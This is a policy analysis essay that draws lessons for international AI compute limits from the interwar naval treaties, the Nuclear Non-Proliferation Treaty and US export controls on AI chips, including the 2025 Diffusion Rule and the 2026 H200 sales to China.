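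The treaty still saved money, since cruisers cost much less than battleships and governments cut their naval budgets. But the battleship ratio gradually became a poorer measure of who would win. Something similar could happen under a cap on training compute. Finke expects models to keep improving under such a cap through better algorithms and training data. These improvements might let the follower close the gap or the leader widen it, even if both complied fully.

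The naval powers tried to solve the problem by limiting more kinds of ship. They met in Geneva in 1927, but the talks collapsed because the Americans and British could not agree on cruisers, and Japan's share was never settled. British and Japanese delegates had agreed on a compromise of 65 percent for Japan in cruisers and destroyers, but Japan's naval leaders in Tokyo rejected it.

### The London treaty of 1930

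A second attempt, in London in 1930, succeeded. An American senator, David Reed, and a Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, negotiated the central compromise in private. The treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives these limits in tons, from which it is easy to calculate Japan's ratio to the United States:

| | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's ratio |
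|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

The heavy cruiser ratio was also better for Japan than it looks. The United States could have eighteen of these ships, but it agreed to finish the last three no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. With fifteen American ships in service, Japan's ratio would be 72 percent. Even if the sixteenth was ready in 1936, the ratio would be 68 percent when the treaty expired at the end of that year.

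Japanese naval officers were still dissatisfied. They had wanted a permanent 70 percent in heavy cruisers and 78,000 tons of submarines. Parity in submarines gave them only two-thirds of that tonnage, and their plan to wear down the American fleet depended on how many submarines Japan had, regardless of how many the Americans had.

France and Italy stayed outside these limits, so the treaty included an "escalator clause" to deal with what they might build. If construction by an outsider threatened a party's security, that party could exceed its own limit after explaining why, and the other two could then expand in proportion. This let the parties raise their limits without ending the agreement. An AI agreement with capable outsiders could use the same device, though members would have to agree on how to measure an outsider's progress.

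### Japan's exit

Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, campaigned publicly against the compromise. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi was more afraid of an arms race and accepted the terms after Emperor Hirohito urged him to conclude a treaty. In July 1930, before Japan had ratified the treaty, senior military leaders told the emperor that the navy opposed extending it beyond 1936. Hamaguchi was shot that November and died the following year. From 1933 a new navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, forced out many of the senior officers who had supported the limits.

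The limits had also damaged naval careers. In 1922 the Naval Academy admitted fewer than a fifth as many cadets as the year before. In May 1932 a group of officers murdered another prime minister, and three of the young officers involved came from the classes most affected by these cuts.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty (Hull, 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). The deadline for ending the treaty in 1936 was 31 December 1934. Finke's survey puts the notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was less than thirteen years old. The Japanese ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to abolish ratios and cut "aggressive" warships as far as possible. Japan had asked the other powers to end the treaty jointly, but they had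 refused.

At a second London conference, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every navy. Davis, the head of the American delegation, replied that equal fleets would not give equal security (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). He argued that a country's safety also depended on distance, coastline and far-off possessions, so parity would give a well-placed country far more than it needed for defence. Both sides said they wanted equality, but Japan meant equal fleets and the United States meant that each navy should be the strongest in its own waters. Japan's delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

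### Breaches of the tonnage limits

The treaties provided no inspectors. Each government had to report the size of its new ships, and the others had little way of checking. Governments scrapped capital ships as agreed, which was easy to see, but several navies built ships heavier than they admitted.

Japan's *Myōkō* cruisers, begun in the mid-1920s, exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by nearly a tenth. Japan later reported its *Mogami* cruisers at 8,500 tons, although they weighed well over 10,000. Italy's *Zara* cruisers weighed more than 11,000 tons, which the British discovered in 1936 when one of the ships, *Gorizia*, came to Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion. In 1934 Italy also began building two battleships that it described as 35,000 tons but that weighed about 40,000.

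The American case was more arguable. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were each about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit for converted carriers. The United States relied on a clause that allowed up to 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack when a navy rebuilt an existing ship. That was a generous reading, since neither ship had been finished. Japan openly used the escalator clause in 1936 to keep more submarines than the London treaty otherwise allowed, and U.S. Department of State officials welcomed its use of the proper procedure.

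These breaches gave some ships better armour or heavier guns but did not change the ranking of the fleets, and no government left the treaties because of them. The parties complied well with limits that others could check by counting ships, and less well with those that depended on honest figures for weight. Counting chips in a known data centre is a little like counting battleships, whereas checking the compute used in a particular training run is more like checking a cruiser's true weight.

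### How much the ratio mattered

The ratio helped to end the treaties. Katō Kanji's followers organised against it for more than a decade, and when Japan gave notice that it was leaving, it cited the ratio as the reason. In 1933 the prime minister, an admiral, traced the turmoil in the navy to Katō Kanji's hostility to what Katō Tomosaburō had accepted in Washington.

Britain also lost rank, but it stayed in the treaty system. It had been the leading naval power for more than a century when it accepted parity with the United States in 1922. Its leaders could tolerate losing first place because they did not expect to fight the Americans. Many Japanese officers did expect to fight them, and Japan's 1923 defence policy described a clash as inevitable sooner or later.

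Japan's expansion in China made such a clash more likely. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, over American objections, and Japan then left the League of Nations. While the two governments were cooperating, Japan could tolerate a fleet too weak to keep the Americans out of the western Pacific. That weakness became a serious problem once Japan was doing things the United States might try to stop. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, described officers who hoped to dominate East Asia and a civilian government that might not be able to restrain them. The armed forces were taking about 47 percent of the national budget.

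Limiting warship construction had also become less attractive economically. In the 1920s governments cut spending on warships to help their economies, but after the Depression began they found that building ships created jobs. Technology also weakened the bargain. In 1929 Japanese naval planners warned that long-range cruisers could link America's scattered Pacific bases and reduce the protection that distance gave Japan. The Washington treaty provided for a conference on technical change after eight years, but it had no rule for adjusting the ratio.

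Grew also thought Japan based its naval policy on a belief that the United States would never build up to its treaty limits. That would explain why Japan left the treaties even though its departure was certain to end American restraint. But Congress had approved a programme in 1934 to reach those limits. Grew misjudged Japan too, expecting it to seek a compromise rather than face a naval race it could not afford.

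The ratio alone probably would not have ended the treaties. Japan accepted it for years under governments that wanted good relations with the United States, and left the treaties after those governments fell. A better ratio might have strengthened the officers who supported limits, but even 70 percent would probably not have satisfied their opponents for long. Katō Kanji had decided by the late 1920s that 70 percent was too low, and by 1934 the navy wanted parity. A government in Beijing might well object to permanent second place in AI for similar reasons, even if a ratio also held back a richer United States.

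The fixed term worked better than the ratio. Japan remained bound for five years after it invaded Manchuria, because it had no ordinary right to leave earlier. Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no capable outsider exists. The naval record gives this some support, but the fixed date also gave the treaty's opponents a deadline. They had four years to prepare for it after the fight over the 1930 London treaty.

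## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Unlike the naval treaties, which also limited the strongest fleets, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 puts almost the whole burden on followers. Five states may keep their nuclear weapons, and every other member must do without them. Yet nearly every state belongs to the treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Scholars disagree about how much of the non-nuclear members' restraint the treaty caused, and about whether weaker states accept their position or stronger states hold them to it.

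### The bargain

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text from the UN's disarmament office, contains these main terms:

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not hand over weapons or help others to make them | Must not make or receive weapons |
| III | Must export nuclear material and equipment only for inspected uses | The same, and must accept inspection of all their own nuclear material |
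| IV | Must share civilian nuclear technology if they can | Have a right to civilian nuclear energy and to take part in the sharing |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | The same |
| X | May leave on three months' notice | The same |

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet this definition. Because the date is fixed, India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. An amendment needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states, so each of them can block any change to the list.

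States without nuclear weapons make a definite commitment not to acquire them and get vaguer promises in return. Article IV provides for help with civilian nuclear energy, but it sets no amount and creates no fund like the one under the Montreal Protocol. Article VI requires negotiations on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and does not require cuts. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion was not binding.

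Civilian nuclear assistance can also defeat the treaty's purpose. India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Rewarding a state with the restricted technology shortens its path to the capability it has renounced. An AI agreement that rewarded restraint with advanced chips would have the same problem.

### Inspections, withdrawal and the 1995 extension

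The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Each non-nuclear state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration against their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to detect quickly if enough material for one bomb goes missing. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

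At first, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked what states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they regularly visited. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. The protocol is optional. About 140 states apply it, but Iran stopped doing so in 2021. A compute cap that relied on states to declare their data centres would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited.

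The IAEA cannot punish a breach itself, but its board can report one to the UN Security Council. The five nuclear-weapon states, which have the lightest duties under the treaty, hold vetoes there, so any one of them can block action against the others.

A member may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council three months before leaving, but no one else has to agree with its explanation.

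The treaty originally had a term of 25 years because West Germany and Italy, among others, had resisted a permanent commitment. On 11 May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, without a vote. In the same package, they agreed to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The test ban has never taken effect, and the Middle East zone does not exist. By agreeing to a permanent treaty, the non-nuclear states gave up their best means of pressure, the option to renew it only for short periods. But they also removed the kind of fixed expiry date that Japanese opponents of the naval limits had been able to plan for.

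### The record

The treaty has 191 parties, counting North Korea. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and France and China joined only in 1992. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Some forecasters in the 1960s expected 25 to 30 within twenty years. The gap is weak evidence that the treaty limited proliferation, since the forecasts may have been wrong.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, and in March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice one day before the period ended. In January 2003 it revived the notice and argued that only one day of the period remained. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council that February, but the treaty's members issued no statement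 on whether it had left. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

The IAEA's board has found six members in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American research institute CSIS, points out that no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is true of North Korea only in a narrow sense, because it produced plutonium while it was a party to the treaty.

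More states have given up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes than have acquired weapons despite the treaty. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia, and Libya abandoned a secret programme in 2003. Bell and colleagues (2023) credit American pressure or persuasion for ending programmes in West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan, though they also think this leverage is declining. Taiwan had already ratified the treaty when the United States made it end its programme, so the treaty alone had not been enough.

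### Whether the treaty itself reduced proliferation

Members of the treaty seek nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but the treaty may not be the cause, because states that don't want weapons have the least reason to stay out. Downs and colleagues raise the same objection about compliance in general. Of 13 statistical studies of the link, six associated the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

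Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve the problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains their method. They treated each state in each year as one observation and estimated how likely that state was to ratify the treaty, using this as a guide to how much it wanted weapons. They then matched similar observations of members and non-members and compared how often each group pursued weapons.

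The estimated annual probability that a state will pursue nuclear weapons is 6.65 percent for states outside the treaty and 1.14 percent for members.

The matching depends on accurate estimates of how much each government wanted nuclear weapons, and governments that want them try to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that an unmeasured factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their result. But there are few cases, and historians often disagree about when a secret programme began or ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases could change the numbers. CSIS calls the study the best statistical evidence available but doubts that statistics can settle the question.

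CSIS also describes how the treaty could restrain a state that joined willingly. A later government may want weapons, but expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans and give its rivals time to stop it. Iran ratified under the shah in 1970, and the Islamic Republic inherited the obligation. The treaty probably had a real effect, but a smaller one than the gap between 6.65 and 1.14 percent.

### Enforcement by the superpowers

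Two familiar explanations of the NPT are that it is a grand bargain, which most states accept because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, and that it is a cartel the strong impose on the weak. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that neither explanation is complete without the other. In the model, some states want weapons whatever others do, and the superpowers must coerce them. Coercion takes substantial resources, so the superpowers can do it only if most states comply willingly.

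Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40 states could build a nuclear bomb. Five want one regardless, and 35 would forgo one if their neighbours did. The superpowers can coerce only eight. If they stop the five, the other 35 have no reason to arm. Otherwise, frightened neighbours follow, and soon more states want weapons than the superpowers can stop.

The superpowers also had to act together, because if the United States withdrew support from a client that was building a bomb, the Soviet Union could offer it protection and gain an ally. Coe and Vaynman argue that until well into the 1960s each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its allies get nuclear weapons. Both superpowers changed their minds, they say, after France and China became more difficult allies, and then cooperated partly in secret, at the expense of other states.

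The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1977 Soviet officials told the Americans that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test, and both governments pressed South Africa not to go ahead. From 1975 the main suppliers of nuclear technology, including both superpowers, met privately in London to agree on export rules. The United States and Canada also threatened to withhold nuclear technology from states that had not ratified the treaty. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had privately advised Japan against ratifying to keep China uncertain about Japan's intentions, but he reversed his advice after India's nuclear test.

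Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, adds that the superpowers could treat states differently. In his model, states that lose little by complying join on the treaty's ordinary terms. The superpowers use extra rewards or threats with states that lose more, and punish those that would lose most, which stay outside. Security guarantees were probably the most important reward. Japan and West Germany could do without a bomb more easily because the United States had promised to defend them.

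Historians accept that the superpowers colluded but doubt that preventing proliferation was a steady priority. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), Leopoldo Nuti argues that Coe and Vaynman give too much weight to France and China. He thinks the main causes of the collusion were the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States and its fear of a West German bomb. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian bomb would cause no serious tension. Moscow did not criticise India's test in 1974.

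American enforcement was selective too. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan useful to the United States, Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said of objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". With Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, the United States settled for persuading each government not to test or announce its weapons. A leading state that enforces limits on others will probably make exceptions for states it needs.

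Superpower cooperation has since weakened. The Security Council imposed ten rounds of sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, and Russia and China voted for all of them. In 2022 Russia and China vetoed another round, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the work of the panel that monitored the existing sanctions. Kaplow (2014) finds strong evidence that the non-proliferation regime's record of violations affects whether states comply later, so lapses in enforcement against one state may also weaken compliance by others.

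Coe and Vaynman's account may also explain why so many states tolerate a ranking far more unequal than the naval ratios. Japan compared its fleet with the American fleet, which it expected to fight. Most non-nuclear states care more about their neighbours than about the nuclear powers, and the treaty holds those neighbours to the same rule. For these states, B is large and R is small in the condition for staying in an agreement.

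For AI, the treaty is a better model for the United States and China jointly restraining third states than for dividing limits between the two. China is one of the five states the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, and it would be unlikely to accept the equivalent of non-nuclear status in an AI agreement. Neither country could coerce the other the way South Africa was once coerced.

### The disarmament promise

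A rival explanation centers on Article VI. On this view, states will not renounce nuclear weapons indefinitely while others keep theirs, so the treaty depends on the belief that its inequality is temporary. Scheinman (2021) describes a long dispute over the link between disarmament and non-proliferation, in which some governments see slow disarmament as bad faith and others attribute it to relations between the major powers.

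Well over a hundred states joined the treaty between 1968 and 1986, even though the world's nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 40,000 warheads to about 70,000 in that time. Arsenals have since fallen to around 12,000, yet complaints about unequal duties have grown louder. The nuclear states' broken promise to disarm seems to matter more when they ask other states to accept further obligations. Brazil, for example, has declined the Additional Protocol and says that the nuclear states should disarm first. Unfairness may therefore have limited the obligations that members accept without reducing membership.

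Some of the dissatisfied states wrote their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans nuclear weapons for all its members alike. It took effect in January 2021, and about 100 states have signed or joined it. Its first review conference, in late 2026, reached nine decisions by consensus (Perera, 2026, *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*). The treaty has done little to change who has nuclear weapons, because no nuclear-armed state has joined and its members had already renounced them. Its members have also stayed in the NPT, which suggests that they still value their neighbours' restraint even though they want the five nuclear-weapon states to do more.

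The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have been moving away from disarmament. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race that would include China. Such a race would make it harder to believe in eventual disarmament and harder for the three countries to enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty together.

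### The 2026 review conference and Iran

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, like those of 2015 and 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said a very important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept this, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

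Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", but the treaty remains in force whether or not a conference reaches agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, such as the proposed Middle East zone in 2015 and a Ukrainian nuclear power station under Russian occupation in 2022. The failures are thus weaker evidence of a revolt against unequal duties than they first appear, although Viet said that other parts of the text had also caused difficulties.

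Iran is the more immediate test. The IAEA's board found it in breach on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day, with the United States joining later. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to the key sites since then, and that a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, damaged nuclear facilities again. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of near-weapons-grade uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. That estimate dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish how much is left or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

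The leading states no longer respond together. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, but Russia and China called the move invalid. In June 2026 the IAEA's board demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Ynetnews, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). Iran replied that routine inspections were "materially impracticable" under attack, according to Iranian state television (PressTV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026). Inspectors can hardly work at a site that may be bombed, but that danger doesn't explain why Iran has not accounted for its uranium in some other way.

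In September members of Iran's parliament submitted a bill to leave the treaty. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said parliament could quickly pass an exit law once the country's leadership decided to leave, as Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reports. The leadership had not made that decision, and Iran was still a member.

Iran now gains little from belonging to the treaty. Sanctions keep it from most civilian nuclear trade, and membership did not prevent two attacks. North Korea left, built nuclear weapons and has not faced a comparable attack. But leaving would end the IAEA's legal right to inspect Iran and could provoke a third attack before Iran had a weapon. Iranian politicians have for years threatened to leave, and they may gain more from making the threat than from carrying it out.

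## American limits on AI chips by country

The United States already limits how much AI computing power other countries can buy. It has controlled sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in January 2025 it announced limits for most of the world. The importing countries never agreed to these limits, so they had no treaty to break or leave. Their effect depended on whether the American government kept them and whether buyers could get around them. The government dropped the worldwide limits after four months, and it has changed its policy on China repeatedly.

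### The Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule. It required an American licence for exports of advanced AI chips to any country, and it also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology. The treatment of a buyer depended on its country's group:

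| Group | Countries | Chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Generally no licence needed if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India and Poland | Licences normally granted up to a national allowance, then refused |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran and other states under American arms embargoes | Licences normally refused |

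BIS put a country in the top group if that country's government had measures to stop chips from reaching American rivals and its firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

Every middle country, whether as large as India or as small as Malta, had the same import allowance for 2025 to 2027. It was 790 million units of "total processing performance", which measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training frontier models in 2024, is rated at about 15,800 units, so the allowance came to roughly 50,000 H100s.

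If a middle country promised to protect the chips and the American government accepted its assurances, BIS could double the country's allowance, though it would stay in the middle group. Companies could get many more chips by applying for "validated" status, which required strict security measures. A validated company from a middle country could install the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in any one country in early 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. None of these chips counted against the national allowance.

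BIS chose the company limits to keep such firms about 12 months behind the largest training clusters. Unlike a fixed compute cap, these limits would have risen every few months.

Companies from the top group could also build in middle countries, but could put no more than 25 percent of their computing power there in total, and no more than 7 percent in any one country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

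BIS also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who obtains them can copy and run the model. Exporting the weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for countries outside the top group. Companies based in top-group countries could still store weights outside the group if they met security conditions. The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained on chips covered by American rules. BIS added no restriction on using the models over the internet.

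Models with published weights were exempt. So was any closed model less capable than the best published one, because rivals would have no reason to steal it. Any developer, including a Chinese one, could therefore have loosened the control by publishing the weights of a more capable model.

### Objections and withdrawal

The groups divided the European Union, placing ten members in the top group and 17 in the middle one. According to the European Parliament (2025), its members complained that this challenged the single market and a common European approach to AI. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, from two European commissioners, called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry body, objected that the United States was treating NATO allies unequally.

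*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, warned that Poland, one of the middle countries, might have to import the most advanced models and that leading foreign companies would find it harder to build data centres there. American chip makers stood to lose sales, and eeNews Europe reported that Nvidia, the largest of them, called the rule "sweeping overreach".

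The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with its main requirements. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The department told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to replace it later.

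The allowances never took effect, so this episode provides no evidence about compliance. It is also weak evidence that unequal limits are bound to collapse, because a new president from the other party had taken office in January and might have dropped the rule even if it had treated every country alike. Still, the second-tier complaint was one of the government's two stated reasons for dropping the rule, so the inequality probably contributed to the decision.

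The United States could easily drop the rule because no other state had promised anything in exchange for it. Dropping it would not lose the United States any other state's restraint, so pB was zero in the condition for staying in an agreement. The United States also faced no penalty or notice period. A treaty with the same three groups of countries would have been harder to negotiate, but also somewhat harder to abandon.

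### Licensed sales to China

The stricter limits on China stayed in place after the withdrawal, but the government began to use them in bargaining. Nvidia had introduced the H20 in late 2023 to comply with American limits. The chip had too little computing power to train large models well, but plenty of memory for running them. On 9 April 2025, the government raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent and told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Three months later, the government promised to grant the licences.

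*Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes how officials disagreed about the reason. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested that allowing sales of the H20 was a concession in return for Chinese rare earth magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had told the Senate there would be no such exchange. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

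President Trump made a larger concession later that year, after meeting President Xi, when he said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip that is suited to training. The government would take a 25 percent cut, which it collected as a tariff by having the chips pass through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications case by case. The conditions include independent testing of the chips in the United States and a requirement that Chinese buyers screen their own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

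Many in Congress disagreed. That month, despite White House opposition, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require export licences for certain AI chips (Roll Call, 2026). ArcaMax reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, endorsed a complaint that the bill would limit Trump's ability to position the United States against China.

American permission led to few sales at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Beijing was also limiting purchases. In 2024 it had introduced energy-efficiency rules that technically barred the H20, and in 2025, according to press reports, it discouraged firms from buying that chip.

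In August 2026 China let the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent import the first H200 chips, under licences it granted case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States had reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each chip cost about $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000 chips in three months, more than Poland's basic allowance for three years would have been under the Diffusion Rule. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping the chips to China (Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report).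 The government had issued new export rules the day before. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

The licensing had drawn criticism by then. Three people told *The Information* that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing firm to assemble H200 servers, although the firm had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company. If the report is accurate, the government's checks on buyers were weak even where it had ample opportunity to make them. An agreement that relied on one government's licensing would need an outside party to audit that licensing.

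### Smuggling, rented chips and Chinese production

Chinese companies can also get computing power without an American licence. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS cited credible reports that some had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries with looser rules. Belfield judged in 2024 that such diversion was relatively small. By mid-2025, Rhodium Group was describing reports of large-scale smuggling, which had won bipartisan support for the Chip Security Act. The bill would require chip makers to verify, through tracking features or regular audits, that each chip stayed where it was supposed to be. A House committee advanced it in March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). The scale of smuggling is hard to establish because successful smuggling leaves no accurate export record.

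Renting computing power abroad is simpler, because the controls apply to shipments of chips. A Chinese company may be able to train a model in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. The Diffusion Rule would have required top-group buyers to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, but its withdrawal removed that safeguard. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend the export controls to rented chips. China requires most H200s to stay abroad, which also encourages its companies to use foreign data centres and keeps the home market open for Chinese chips.

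Huawei makes the leading Chinese alternative, the Ascend. Rhodium Group reported in July 2025 that American government sources put Huawei's capacity for that year at 200,000 chips, while others expected 700,000 or more. The estimates differ partly because Huawei had secretly obtained components from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, through two little-known Chinese firms. Some of Huawei's output therefore depended on evading the controls and didn't reflect what China could make alone. Nvidia had already shipped more than 3.6 million of its newest chips that year, and 700,000 is less than a fifth of that.

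Chinese chipmakers' large share of their home market doesn't prove that their chips are plentiful or as good as foreign ones, because foreign companies can barely enter that market. By August 2026 James thought the H200 had come too late for Nvidia because domestic chips dominated the Chinese market, but the $2.4 billion of purchases that followed suggest that Chinese companies still wanted more than domestic suppliers could offer.

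### Whether the limits preserve a lead

Rhodium Group distinguishes two American strategies. The Biden administration tried to freeze the performance of the chips China could buy, so that the American lead would grow as technology advanced. The Trump administration moved towards a sliding scale that lets American companies sell better chips as Chinese ones improve. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, which would deny Huawei the customers and income it needs to catch up.

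The freeze looked less effective after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with the best American ones. Supporters of controls replied that DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy. They also argued that limits on chipmaking equipment, which might matter more in the end, needed more time to work. A country short of chips may be able to train one good model but struggle to run it for hundreds of millions of users, so some supporters wanted to ban the H20 as well.

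Rhodium Group doubts that the sliding scale can keep China dependent on American chips. Chinese companies have learned that access can end suddenly, so they have reason to support Huawei even while they buy from Nvidia. The policy gives Beijing a second reason to improve its own chips, because each improvement would bring permission to buy better American ones.

Events in 2026 mostly support Rhodium Group on this point. China rationed the H200 even though it was short of computing power, which suggests that it valued independence over a quick gain. But China had made domestic chips a national goal years before 2022, so this does not show that the freeze caused the drive for self-reliance, and nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without controls. Most plausibly, the limits slowed Chinese companies for several years and also strengthened their reasons to stop relying on American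 suppliers, reasons that remained after the United States relaxed the limits.

### Chip access as a reward for joining

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would let only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips. An international agency would set the safety standards and check whether members met them. A country that failed could regain access by fixing the problem.

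Belfield would build the system in four steps:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies.
2. Suppliers record who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.
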